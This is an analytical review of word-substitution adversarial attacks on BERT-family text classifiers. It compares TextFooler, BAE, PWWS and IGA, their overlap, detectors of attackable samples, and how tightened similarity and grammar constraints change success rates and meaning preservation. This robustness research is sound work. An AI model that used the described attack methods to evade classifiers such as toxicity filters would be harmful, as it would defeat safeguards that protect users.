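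Some of the disagreement on text may come from the greedy searches' overestimates, because errors in either ranking pull the correlation towards zero. But only very large errors could hide agreement as strong as that on pictures. The observed correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two rankings' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no error. If half the variation in each ranking were error, a true correlation of 0.8 would still appear as about 0.4.

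### What four attacks flip between them

Raina and Gales next ran all four attacks, each with its default constraints, on the SST-2 test sentences and counted how many correctly classified sentences at least one attack could flip.

| Attack | BERT | XLNet | RoBERTa | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 80.7% | 79.1% | 85.4% | 76.1% |
| BAE | 63.9% | 60.8% | 65.3% | 60.7% |
| PWWS | 78.2% | 70.8% | 74.9% | 73.3% |
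| IGA | 80.6% | 74.4% | 77.0% | 73.9% |
| Any of the four | 96.1% | 98.1% | 98.0% | 97.3% |

How much the four sets of flipped sentences overlap can be judged from the BERT column. If the successes were fully nested, so that every sentence flipped by a weaker attack also flipped under TextFooler, the union would be 80.7%. If each attack succeeded independently of the others, the share of sentences surviving all four would be the product of the failure rates:

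$$0.193 \times 0.361 \times 0.218 \times 0.194 \approx 0.003,$$

and the union would be about 99.7%. The observed 96.1% is much closer to independence. Put another way, TextFooler failed on 19.3% of the sentences, and the other three attacks flipped about four fifths of those.

A small group of sentences seems to resist every attack, even though the attacks differ on most of the rest. BERT classified about 1,670 test sentences correctly. If the attacks succeeded independently of one another, about 5 of those sentences would remain unflipped, but about 65 did. The other three models also had more unflipped sentences than independence predicts, by factors of roughly three to seven.

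Raina and Gales take the high union as further evidence that different attacks can flip different samples, but it is weaker evidence than the rank correlations. Four attacks will together flip more sentences than one unless they all fail on exactly the same sentences. Since each attack alone succeeds on 60% to 85% of the samples, the union would be high even if the attacks mostly flipped the same ones. The union also includes sentences flipped under the loosest constraints in the group. PWWS has no distance limit, so a sentence counts as flipped however far PWWS moved it from the original.

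Combined attacks also succeed on a similarly high share of samples against a newer model, but the share falls when the edits are checked. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combined character, word and sentence attacks against Jev, a model that maps an instruction and a text directly to a decision. On a sample of 50 SST-2 reviews, at least one edit succeeded on 93.9% or 100% of the reviews that Jev had judged correctly, depending on the answer format. Counting only edits from which two other language models could still recover the correct label lowered these rates to 73.5% and 67.3%, respectively. Each added attack produces more edits that fail this check, and without the check, one such edit is enough to count a sample as attackable.

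The overlap between attacks also varies with the dataset. Asthana and colleagues ran twelve attacks on BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, with at most 500 queries per text. On Civil Comments, a set of reader comments from news sites, all twelve attacks often flipped the same toxic comment. If the attacks succeeded independently of one another at the rates they report, all twelve would succeed on about 5% of the comments. On long IMDB film reviews, more than three attacks rarely succeeded on the same text.

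Part of that contrast comes from how many reviews each attack ran on. On IMDB, TextFooler succeeded 9,900 times at a rate of 51%, which implies about 19,000 attempts. VIPER, which substitutes look-alike letters, succeeded 38,800 times at a rate of 88%, which implies about 44,000 attempts, and an attack can't succeed on a review it never ran on. On Civil Comments, the counts imply about 30,000 attempts for every attack, so the heavy overlap there is more reliable. Perhaps the toxic label often depends on one or two offensive words, and any attack that can alter those will succeed.

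### A detector that learned TextFooler

Measuring minimum perturbation sizes requires attacking every sample repeatedly, so Raina and Gales trained a detector to predict the outcome. The detector failed on BAE, which shows the practical effect of the low rank correlations.

The detector is a small neural network with one hidden layer. Its input is the list of 768 numbers with which a classifier represents a text in its final layer, and its output is the probability that the text is attackable. Raina and Gales trained one detector for each of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, using TextFooler's results on the validation samples as the right answers. For a new text, they averaged the three probabilities $p_k$ and raised the average to a power:

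$$p(\text{attackable on every model}) \approx \left[\frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} p_k\right]^{\alpha}.$$

The exponent lowers the estimate because fewer samples are attackable on every model than on any single one. It doesn't change the order of the samples, so it doesn't affect the best F1 score over all cut-offs.

They tested the detector on unseen texts and on ELECTRA, the classifier they had held back. For comparison, they flagged the texts with the least confident predictions, using either ELECTRA's own confidence or the average confidence of the other three models. For robust samples, they flagged the most confident predictions instead.

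With TextFooler, the detector was clearly better than confidence at finding sentences attackable on ELECTRA. Its F1 score on SST-2 was 0.461, against 0.244 for ELECTRA's confidence and 0.243 for the average. If the detector's precision and recall were both 0.461, nearly half of the sentences it flagged would be attackable, compared with at most 13.8% of sentences flagged at random. The gain on the tweets was smaller, 0.516 against 0.457. Raina and Gales write that the detector did best in every setting, but in their scores confidence did better at finding SST-2 sentences that were attackable on ELECTRA but not on all the other models, and tweets attackable only on ELECTRA.

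The next table gives the F1 scores for samples that are attackable, or robust, on all four models. The scores are comparable only within a row, because F1 depends on how common the samples are.

| Samples to find | Attack | Dataset | ELECTRA's confidence | Average confidence of the others | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable | TextFooler | SST-2 | 0.103 | 0.110 | 0.281 |
| Attackable | TextFooler | Twitter | 0.299 | 0.300 | 0.435 |
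| Attackable | BAE | SST-2 | 0.555 | 0.555 | 0.555 |
| Attackable | BAE | Twitter | 0.583 | 0.582 | 0.582 |
| Robust | TextFooler | SST-2 | 0.165 | 0.156 | 0.302 |
| Robust | TextFooler | Twitter | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.091 |
| Robust | BAE | SST-2 | 0.02 | 0.129 | 0.250 |
| Robust | BAE | Twitter | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

With BAE, the detector lost all its advantage at finding attackable samples. Three different methods scored 0.555 on the same sentences, which strongly suggests that none of them could do better than flagging everything. If so, about 38% of the sentences were attackable (0.555/(2 − 0.555)), and the same calculation gives about 41% for the tweets. For TextFooler at 0.15, the figures were at most 5.4% and 17.6%. The threshold of 0.03 was supposed to give BAE a comparable number of attackable samples, but it still produced several times as many that were attackable on all four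 models.

The detector did carry over to some extent for robust sentences, scoring 0.250 on SST-2 against 0.129 for the better confidence measure. Raina and Gales suggest in a footnote that robust samples are similar across attacks. More sentences than expected survived all four attacks, which also suggests this, but the detector's score is based on very few cases. The F1 bound from ELECTRA's confidence implies that at most about 20 of the 1,820 sentences were robust to BAE on all four models. If there were 18, a detector could score 0.25 by flagging 18 sentences and being right about four or five. The Twitter result can't be used to test this, because the same bound implies that at most one of the 2,000 tweets was robust.

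The image detector transferred to a new attack much better. Raina and Gales trained it on FGSM attacks and tested it on projected gradient descent. It scored 0.893 at finding universally attackable CIFAR-100 images, compared with 0.871 for the better confidence measure. At finding robust images, it scored 0.233, compared with 0.006.

### Which difference between the attacks matters

Raina and Gales tentatively suggest that the attackable samples differ between text attacks because the attacks permit different edits. This is plausible, because two attacks that permitted the same edits and used the same distance measure would rank the samples identically, given the same model and a perfect search.

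Different permitted sets could reorder the samples. In "the acting is superb", TextFooler has to find a near-synonym of "superb" that changes the classifier's prediction, while BAE can try "terrible". TextFooler can fail entirely on an unusual word with no close neighbours in the embedding, but BAE can always get a replacement from BERT. The image results also fit this explanation, since every image attack may change any pixel.

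But the image attacks also all measure the size of a change by the largest change to any single pixel, so this shared distance measure could explain their agreement just as well. The text attacks differ in more than one way. The table combines the constraints that Raina and Gales list with the search methods that *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives for the library's versions of the attacks.

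| Attack | Source of replacements | Part-of-speech check | Distance limits | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted embeddings | Yes | Word and sentence | Greedy |
| BAE | BERT | Yes | Sentence | Greedy |
| PWWS | WordNet | No | None | Greedy |
| IGA | Counter-fitted embeddings | No | Word and share of words changed | Genetic |

Different distance measures are an obvious explanation for the low rank correlation between TextFooler and BAE, since both attacks use the same kind of search. If TextFooler's size is usually a word distance and BAE's is always a sentence distance, the rankings could differ even if both attacks found the same edits. In the union of all four attacks, the search method also differs, and Yoo and colleagues' comparison showed how much that alone can matter.

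The software may add another difference. Raina and Gales do not name the implementation they used. If it was TextAttack's and they kept its exception for texts shorter than 15 words, every short sentence that BAE could flip would have a distance of 0 and tie for first in BAE's ranking. TextAttack's version of TextFooler would still record a word distance for those sentences. This difference alone could lower the correlation, and would help explain why so many sentences were attackable at 0.03.

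TextFooler and IGA draw on the same embeddings, so if permitted edits are the main reason attacks flip different sentences, TextFooler should share more flipped sentences with IGA than with BAE. Checking this needs no new attacks, but Raina and Gales report only the union of all four attacks, which doesn't show the overlap for any pair. The check would also be imperfect, because TextFooler and IGA differ in their searches and limits.

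A proper test would change one component at a time, and could model its attacks on the variants that *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) builds in TextAttack under shared sets of constraints. Two of these variants use the same greedy search and up to 50 candidates per word, but one takes the candidates from counter-fitted embeddings and the other from a language model. Another pair does the same with beam search, which follows several partly edited texts at once instead of keeping only the best one.

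To apply this design to attackability, an experimenter would compute each sample's minimum perturbation size under every variant, measured as sentence distance from the original text, without the exception for short texts. Comparing rankings from variants that use the same source of words but different searches would show how much disagreement the search alone produces. If rankings from different sources of words agreed much less than these do, the permitted edits would be responsible. If they agreed about as well, the distance measure would become the most likely explanation, and restoring TextFooler's word limit should bring the disagreement back.

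## Tightening TextFooler to thresholds set by human judges

Morris and colleagues kept TextFooler's search method and its source of replacement words, but tightened its thresholds until human judges agreed that the edited texts preserved their meaning. The tightened version, TFAdjusted, flipped between 5% and 15% of the texts it attacked, compared with between 85% and 95% for the original.

### Four kinds of constraint

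TextFooler's edits to short film reviews broke three of the four kinds of constraint that Morris and colleagues distinguish, all but overlap.

- Semantics, or meaning: TextFooler turned a "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike".
- Grammaticality: "A grating, emaciated flick" became "A grates, lanky flick".
- Overlap: replacing "film" with "motion picture" would break a tight limit on Levenshtein distance, even though the meaning stays the same.
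- Non-suspicion: "Great character interaction" became "Gargantuan character interaction".

To measure how often such failures occur, Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on three sets of reviews. They also ran an older attack, which Alzantot and colleagues published in 2018, against an LSTM on long IMDB film reviews. It also swaps near-synonyms but searches with a genetic algorithm. For each attack and dataset, ten crowd workers saw each of 100 successful edits beside the original text and rated how far they agreed that the changes preserved its meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues proposed that a valid edit should average at least 4 ("agree"). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70.

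Jin and colleagues had reported much better ratings for TextFooler. Their judges called each edited text similar, ambiguous or dissimilar to the original, and film reviews scored 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. Morris and colleagues attribute the higher ratings to the wording of the question, because people tend to call two passages similar when they share nearly all their words, even if one changed word reverses the meaning. The wording may not explain the whole gap, since Jin and colleagues' judges rated attacks on an LSTM rather than BERT. Still, *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) also reports low ratings, with human judges finding that only 7% of the edited texts kept their meaning.

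Morris and colleagues checked grammar with LanguageTool, an open-source proofreading program. It found more errors in the edited text than in the original for 50% of TextFooler's edits and 32% of the genetic attack's.

To measure suspicion, they mixed original and edited film reviews and asked workers which ones a computer had altered. The workers were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They caught 57% of the edited reviews and wrongly flagged 18.6% of the originals. A larger survey, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), found a similar detection rate of 60.3% with 378 participants and nine attacks.

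### How ratings became limits of 0.90 and 0.98

Morris and colleagues set the word-similarity threshold first. They showed workers pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves the meaning of a sentence. They then grouped the pairs into bins 0.02 wide by cosine similarity in the counter-fitted embedding and averaged the ratings in each bin. They used the resulting curve to choose a minimum cosine similarity of 0.90.

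With that limit fixed, they ran the attack at five minimum sentence cosines from 0.95 to 0.99. For each setting, ten workers rated each of 100 edited texts on the same five-point scale as before. At 0.98, the workers on average agreed that the edits preserved the meaning. This sentence limit depends on the word limit, because the workers only saw texts whose swaps had already passed 0.90.

In terms of distance, the word threshold fell from TextFooler's default of 0.50 to 0.10, and the sentence threshold from 0.122 to 0.02. Some papers limit the Euclidean distance between word vectors instead. For vectors $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ of length one, at an angle $\theta$, the two measures are interchangeable:

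$$\lVert \mathbf{u} - \mathbf{v} \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta.$$

A minimum cosine of 0.90 is thus the same rule as a maximum Euclidean distance of about 0.45.

The workers often disagreed. On the texts at the 0.98 threshold, an average of 5.6 out of 10 workers chose the most common answer, compared with 5.09 on the original attacks' texts. An average score of 4 can therefore include scores from several workers who thought the meaning had changed.

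The new sentence limit is also hard to compare with the old one, because it may not use TextFooler's encoder, USE. Morris and colleagues say in their paper that they measured the 0.98 with a BERT encoder trained to judge sentence similarity, but in their code repository they call it a USE cosine. Each encoder has its own scale, so the same number can be stricter on one than on another.

*Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov, 2022) shows that TFAdjusted's success rate against RoBERTa depends on the encoder. With USE, the attack flipped only 0.3% of short film reviews, far below the 10.6% that Morris and colleagues report for BERT. RoBERTa was no harder to attack in general, since TextFooler flipped 96.4% of the same reviews. TFAdjusted flipped 5.7% with BERTScore, which compares texts by matching the BERT vectors of their words, and 12.6% with Herel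 and colleagues' own encoder. They set the limit for their own encoder at 0.95. They may have kept 0.98 for USE, where that limit is much stricter than it is with the BERT encoder.

Limits this tight are still used. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) set a minimum cosine similarity of 0.990 for edits to language-model queries.

### Success before and after

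Besides the two similarity limits, TFAdjusted uses LanguageTool to reject edits that add grammatical errors. It applies all three constraints at every step of the search. Morris and colleagues tested it on the three sets of reviews and on SNLI and MNLI, two collections of sentence pairs. For each pair, the classifier decides whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The table gives success rates against BERT and the workers' average ratings of meaning. The last column gives the share of TextFooler's edits that, according to LanguageTool, added grammatical errors.

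| Dataset | Success, TextFooler | Success, TFAdjusted | Meaning, TextFooler | Meaning, TFAdjusted | New grammar errors, TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 | 52.8% |
| Yelp | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 | 61.2% |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 | 28.3% |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | not rated | not rated | 26.7% |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | not rated | not rated | 20.1% |

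With the tighter thresholds, TextFooler's success rate fell by 71 to 88 percentage points. On Yelp, it flipped about one-eighteenth as many texts as before. The edits also became harder to spot, with workers correctly telling original film reviews from edited ones 58.8% of the time, down from 69.2%.

TextFooler's success rates on the three sets of reviews probably come from Jin and colleagues' original runs, because they match, to the decimal, the rates implied by the accuracies published there. When Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler themselves on the short film reviews, it flipped 91.1%. The "before" and "after" columns may therefore describe separately trained copies of BERT, but a difference of a few points is small compared with these drops.

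Part of the drop may come from a change in what the encoder compares. Morris and colleagues say the sentence limit applies between the original and the edited text. If TFAdjusted's code follows that description, it also stops the drift that TextAttack's version of TextFooler allows. In Hauser and colleagues' test, stopping that drift alone removed a large share of the flips.

The limits raised the edits' average ratings, though Yelp's 3.94 is just short of the target of 4. Even with an average of 4, individual edits can score well below it. Herel and colleagues checked this with five judges of their own. With their encoder, TFAdjusted's success rate on short film reviews was 12.6%, which they estimated would fall to 11.8% if only meaning-preserving edits counted. On Yelp, the same check lowered the rate from 8.2% to an estimated 4.5%.

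In one random sample of ten film reviews, TextFooler succeeded on nine and TFAdjusted on one. TextFooler flipped a negative review by changing "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", but TFAdjusted found no permitted edit that flipped it. The review that both attacks flipped praised a film's "clever bits". TextFooler changed "bits" to "smithereens", and TFAdjusted changed it to "traits".

Morris and colleagues also trained BERT on its original training data plus the successful edits from either TextFooler or TFAdjusted. From 9,595 film reviews, TextFooler had produced 7,382 such edits and TFAdjusted 825. Adding TextFooler's edits lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary reviews, while adding TFAdjusted's raised it slightly. Wrong labels could explain the loss, because an edit that reverses a review's meaning still carries the old label. But TextFooler's set was also about nine times as large,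 so the comparison does not isolate the effect of edit quality.

Neither set made BERT significantly harder to attack, averaged over five training runs. Jin and colleagues had reported that such training raised accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 18.7% on film reviews. Morris and colleagues saw large differences between training runs and suggest that Jin and colleagues may have trained a single model per dataset and happened to see an improvement.

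### The word limit does most of the work

Morris and colleagues reran TFAdjusted with one constraint removed at a time to separate the effects of the three. With all three in place, the MNLI figure in this experiment is 14.3%, slightly below the 14.8% they report elsewhere.

| Dataset | All three constraints | Without the grammar checker | Without the sentence limit | Without the word limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
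| IMDB | 13.9% | 15.0% | 45.0% | 87.1% |
| Yelp | 5.3% | 5.8% | 22.9% | 74.6% |
| Short film reviews | 10.6% | 11.6% | 28.7% | 52.9% |
| SNLI | 7.2% | 9.0% | 31.2% | 69.8% |
| MNLI | 14.3% | 15.4% | 44.4% | 82.7% |

Removing the word limit raised the success rate by 42 to 73 percentage points, and removing the sentence limit raised it by 18 to 31. The grammar checker changed it by less than 2 points on every dataset. This fits Raina and Gales' threshold sweep, where TextFooler flipped fewer texts, apparently also because of the limit on word distance.

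Without the word limit, TFAdjusted flipped 87.1% of IMDB reviews, slightly more than TextFooler did with its loose defaults, so a sentence limit of 0.98 alone did almost nothing to protect these reviews. One likely reason is their length, which averages 215 words. Swapping one word in a text that long barely changes the vector of the whole text, even if the new word fits badly. The word limit is equally strict in long and short texts. On the short film reviews, which average 20 words, the sentence limit alone held the success rate to 52.9%. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because the attacked sentences in MNLI average only 11 words and the rate there still reached 82.7%.

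These figures measure what each constraint adds once the other two are in place, not what it would do alone. The grammar checker might reject many of TextFooler's original edits, but the two similarity limits already exclude most of those edits.

### Greedy and genetic search under equal limits

Jin and colleagues had presented TextFooler as a stronger attack than the genetic one. Against an LSTM on IMDB, they reported success rates of 99.7% for TextFooler and 97.0% for the genetic attack. On SNLI, against InferSent, an older sentence-pair classifier, the rates were 95.8% and 70.0%. But TextFooler accepted replacements whose word embeddings had a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original's, while the genetic attack required 0.75. TextFooler's higher success rates could therefore come from a better search or just from the looser limit.

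Morris and colleagues separated the two explanations by running both search methods against a BERT classifier on 1,000 short film reviews, first with TextFooler's constraints and then with TFAdjusted's.

| Constraints | Search | Success rate | Words changed | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler's | Greedy | 91.1% | 18.9% | 77 |
| TextFooler's | Genetic | 95.0% | 17.2% | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted's | Greedy | 10.6% | 11.1% | 27 |
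| TFAdjusted's | Genetic | 12.0% | 11.0% | 4,432 |

Under equal constraints, the genetic search had the higher success rate both times, by 3.9 points with the loose constraints and 1.4 points with the tight ones. The larger lead is probably real, but the smaller one could be chance with this many reviews. Changing the search method changed the success rate by a few points, whereas changing the constraints changed it by more than 80. Morris and colleagues conclude that TextFooler's reported advantage came from lenient constraints.

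The genetic search used about 160 times as many queries as TFAdjusted under the same limits and found barely any more successful edits. This also helps rule out the possibility that TFAdjusted's success rate is low only because its greedy search misses permitted edits that would work. For most of these reviews, a permitted edit that flips BERT is probably rare or absent.

Yoo and colleagues' comparison of search methods is a second test, with more datasets and three sources of replacement words. They set every similarity threshold to 0.9, citing Morris and colleagues' finding that high thresholds preserve meaning. For USE they used angular similarity, where 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees, or a cosine of 0.951.

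Each cell in the table lists the success rates against BERT for TextFooler's search, the genetic search, and a beam search that keeps the eight most promising texts at each step.

| Dataset | Counter-fitted embeddings | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 33.7% / 37.6% / 42.7% | 54.3% / 62.1% / 67.3% | 91.9% / 89.3% / 95.6% |
| Short film reviews | 17.0% / 21.8% / 21.8% | 54.0% / 65.6% / 65.8% | 53.6% / 80.0% / 81.2% |
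| SNLI | 18.5% / 20.0% / 20.1% | 46.7% / 52.2% / 52.6% | 84.8% / 89.0% / 89.4% |

The genetic search beat TextFooler's in eight of these nine comparisons, and in all six that Yoo and colleagues ran against an LSTM. This supports Morris and colleagues' result, including on SNLI, where Jin and colleagues reported TextFooler's largest lead. But the genetic search beat beam search in only one of the 15 comparisons and used more queries in 11.

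The permitted edits again mattered more than the search method in most cases. With TextFooler's search on SNLI, replacing the embeddings with HowNet raised the success rate from 18.5% to 84.8%, while changing the search method on SNLI never added more than 6 points. The main exception was short film reviews with HowNet, where beam search added 27.6 points.

Yoo and colleagues' results also show that a word limit of 0.90 doesn't determine the success rate by itself. They used that limit with the counter-fitted embeddings, as TFAdjusted does, but used BERTScore and a part-of-speech check instead of the tight sentence limit and LanguageTool. With these constraints, TextFooler's search succeeded on 33.7% of Yelp reviews, compared with 5.3% for TFAdjusted.

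### Valid edits that the limits reject

Hauser and colleagues object to setting the threshold at the similarity where the average rating reaches "agree", because this discards every valid edit below it. In their own ratings of 400 word swaps, valid swaps were more common at higher similarity, but some swaps below Morris and colleagues' limits were also valid.

In an invented example, workers rate ten word pairs with a cosine of about 0.80, giving four of them an average of 4.5 and the other six an average of 2.5. The overall average is 3.3, so a rule that requires an average of 4 rejects all ten, including the four good ones. Of ten other pairs with a cosine of 0.92, eight average 4.5 and two average 2.5. Their overall average is 4.1, so the rule accepts all ten, including the two bad ones. Raising the cosine threshold removes good swaps along with bad ones, and the point where the average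 crosses 4 is not necessarily the best balance.

Herel and colleagues' results suggest that tighter thresholds can remove many flips that preserve meaning. They asked judges whether the original and edited texts had a similar meaning, and used the answers to estimate how often each attack succeeded with the meaning intact. On short film reviews, the estimate for TextFooler with USE was 41.5%. TFAdjusted with USE flipped only 0.3% of the reviews, whether or not the meaning survived, so its limits removed nearly all of the meaning-preserving flips that TextFooler had found. On Yelp, there were far fewer such flips to remove, because the estimate for TextFooler was only 7.2%.

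The estimate of 41.5% depends on a more lenient test than Morris and colleagues used. Herel and colleagues counted an edit as valid if it averaged at least 2.5 on a four-point scale, the midpoint between full disagreement and full agreement. They also worded their question in terms of similarity, which Morris and colleagues had warned against. A stricter test would lower the figure, but it would have to reject almost all the edits they counted as valid to reach 0.3%.

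Morris and colleagues do not present their limits as the best choice for every purpose. A researcher who wants nearly every reported flip to be valid can accept TFAdjusted's lower success rate, but that rate may be far too low as an estimate of how many samples have any valid flip. Looser limits may not restore the original success rates. Under Hauser and colleagues' milder limits of 0.80 for words and 0.90 for sentences, TextFooler's success rate on Yelp was still only 11.1%.

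### Wrong verb forms that pass the grammar checker

Morris and colleagues report that none of TFAdjusted's edits introduced a grammatical error. They measured this with LanguageTool, the same program that had filtered the edits, so the result was almost guaranteed. They note that LanguageTool has trouble with the short film reviews, which are all in lower case with spaces around the punctuation.

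Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested how well the grammar checker LanguageTool detects errors. They took 1,039 AG News texts in which LanguageTool found no errors and changed the verbs to wrong forms, using a rule that always makes a correct sentence ungrammatical. They altered an average of 4.37 verbs per text, but LanguageTool flagged an average of only 0.97 errors. If each flag corresponds to one altered verb, LanguageTool missed more than three quarters of them.

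LanguageTool relies heavily on hand-written rules, so it catches wrong verb forms that match a rule but can miss others. In 3,115 texts edited by TextFooler and the genetic attack, it found 328 cases like "can't compares", where the verb should be in its base form, compared with 25 in the original texts.

This weakness matters more under a strict limit on word similarity. Inflected forms of a word, such as "recommend" and "recommends", tend to lie closer together in the counter-fitted embedding than real synonyms do. A minimum cosine of 0.90 therefore favours inflected forms, and the grammar checker misses many of the ungrammatical ones. Chiang and Lee read through TFAdjusted's edits and found that they were often ungrammatical changes of verb form. Morris and colleagues' opening example of a TFAdjusted success also changes an inflection, but of a noun. Replacing "film" with "films" in "Skip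 the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" changed BERT's classification from negative to positive.

If many of TFAdjusted's flips are ungrammatical, fewer than the reported 5% to 15% of texts have a flip that meets all of Morris and colleagues' constraints. Chiang and Lee did not count the ungrammatical flips. Herel and colleagues told their judges to ignore typos and grammatical inconsistencies, so their ratings can't be used to count them either.

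## Adding one word-similarity limit to four attacks

Limiting word distance had the largest effect on TFAdjusted, and a much looser limit also had a large effect on other attacks. Hauser and colleagues added this looser limit to PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE, which had none. Every replacement had to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with the original word in the counter-fitted embedding, as TextFooler already requires. The three attacks lost between 47% and 99% of their successes.

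The attacks targeted two BERT classifiers, one trained on AG News and the other on Yelp reviews of at most 80 words. Texts in both sets average about 45 words. The classifiers labeled 94.6% of the news stories and 97.3% of the reviews correctly. Hauser and colleagues drew 1,000 test texts at random from each set and ran TextAttack's versions of the four attacks on them, first with the default constraints and then with the added limit.

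| Attack | AG News, default | AG News, word limit | Yelp, default | Yelp, word limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 84.99% | 84.99% | 90.47% | 90.47% |
| BERT-Attack | 79.43% | 20.72% | 93.47% | 49.53% |
| PWWS | 64.95% | 16.38% | 92.23% | 33.26% |
| BAE | 14.27% | 0.32% | 31.50% | 0.41% |

With the limit, BAE flipped only about three news stories and four reviews. A replacement now has to be among BERT's proposals, lie close to the original word and keep the sentence cosine above 0.936, and very few words meet all three conditions. BERT rarely proposes synonyms. When Chiang and Lee hid words from AG News stories, BERT's top 30 suggestions for each word included an average of 0.08 WordNet synonyms in the right sense. The 30 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embedding included an average of 0.22, which is still very few, but TextFooler draws its candidates from that embedding,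 so it has many that pass the limit.

The limit also changes which attack looks strongest. On Yelp, TextFooler moves from third place to first, 41 percentage points ahead of BERT-Attack. TextFooler was already first on AG News, but the limit widens its lead from 6 points to 64.

Much of that lead comes from TextFooler's drifting sentence check. Without the drift, TextFooler's success rates are 25.0% on AG News and 49.2% on Yelp, close to BERT-Attack's 20.7% and 49.5%. The comparison is still uneven because TextFooler has a much stricter sentence limit than BERT-Attack.

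### Ratings of single swaps

Hauser and colleagues asked crowd workers whether individual word swaps made by the default attacks preserved meaning. For each attack, ten workers rated each of 100 word pairs shown without context, and five workers rated each of another 100 swaps shown in an 11-word stretch of text with the changed word highlighted. They rated their agreement that the swap preserved the meaning from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In a trial run, many workers accepted "bad" as a replacement for "good", apparently because both words fit the same sentences. The final survey of word pairs therefore included an explanation and some test pairs, such as "sofa" and "couch".

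| Attack | Average, word pairs | Above 5, word pairs | Average, in context | Above 5, in context | Above 6, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.88 | 22% | 3.47 | 24% | 12% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 21% | 2.70 | 13% | 6% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 4% | 2.55 | 7% | 3% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 0% | 1.85 | 3% | 2% |

A rating of 5 means "somewhat agree" and 6 means "agree". With 100 swaps per attack, the 24% for TextFooler has a margin of error of about 8 points. BAE did worst, although its sentence limit is the strictest of the four.

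PWWS scored almost as well as TextFooler on word pairs shown without context but much worse on pairs shown in context. WordNet lists synonyms for every sense of a word, and PWWS does not check which sense the text uses. For example, "urge" is a synonym for one sense of "recommend", but it does not fit in "I highly recommend it". To measure how often this happens, Chiang and Lee used software to identify the sense of each word that PWWS had replaced in 4,140 successful edits of AG News stories. Of 26,600 replacements, 20.2% matched the sense in the text and 75.4% belonged to another sense. Most of the rest were other forms of the same word. This check, which used no human raters, also suggests that only a minority of PWWS's swaps preserve the meaning.

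### From single swaps to whole texts

Most successful edits change several words. Hauser and colleagues call an edit valid only if every swap in it is acceptable, and they estimate the valid share from the ratings of single swaps. If $p(i)$ is the share of successful edits that change $i$ words, and $q$ is the share of swaps that raters accept, the estimate is

$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} p(i)\,q^{\,i},$$

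where $N$ is the largest number of words an attack may change. For TextFooler, with $q = 0.24$, the formula makes 24% of one-word edits valid, 0.24² or about 6% of two-word edits, and 0.24³ or 1.4% of three-word edits. Chiang and Lee report that TextFooler changes about nine words in an average AG News text. At nine words, the formula gives about three valid edits in a million.

The shortest edits therefore account for nearly all of the estimate. When Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on their training texts, 11% of its successful edits on AG News and 26% on Yelp changed only one or two words. Even if all of these short edits changed one word and all the other edits changed three, the formula would give 3.9% on AG News and 7.3% on Yelp.

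Requiring an average rating of 5 for each swap, Hauser and colleagues estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successes preserve the meaning, as do slightly fewer of PWWS's, under 2% of BERT-Attack's and about 1% of BAE's. Jin and colleagues had listed preserving meaning as one of TextFooler's three advantages. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2022) also question such claims because they find that the edited texts on which pretrained language models fail are mostly unnatural.

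### How much depends on independence

Multiplying the shares assumes that each swap's acceptability is independent of the others'. Hauser and colleagues admit that it isn't, since each swap affects the ones that follow, but argue that their estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. All the attacks except PWWS try to maximise sentence similarity at the last swap, which makes that swap milder than the others. The researchers also expect readers to become less willing to say that a text has kept its meaning as changes add up, even if each change would be acceptable alone.

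The expectation about readers is plausible, but they did not ask workers to rate whole texts. The argument about the last swap also weakens their estimate for one-word edits, where the only swap is also the last. Suppose a typical edit has nine swaps, and 60% of last swaps and 20% of the others are acceptable. The overall share is then about 24%, which matches the ratings, but 60% of one-word edits would be valid instead of 24%. Since short edits account for most of the estimate, the total would roughly double.

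Acceptable swaps may also cluster in certain texts, because some texts contain more words with close synonyms. If 60% of the swaps were acceptable in 40% of the texts and none were in the rest, the overall share would again be 24%. But 14.4% of two-word edits would be valid (0.4 × 0.6²), compared with about 6% if swaps were acceptable independently of one another.

At the extreme, the swaps in any one text would be either all acceptable or all unacceptable, so the valid share would equal the share of acceptable swaps, which is 24% for TextFooler and at most 13% for the other attacks. If swaps in short edits are no better than average, then at least about three-quarters of TextFooler's successes contain a swap that raters would reject. This is much weaker than the 96% estimate, but it doesn't assume that the swaps in a text are independent.

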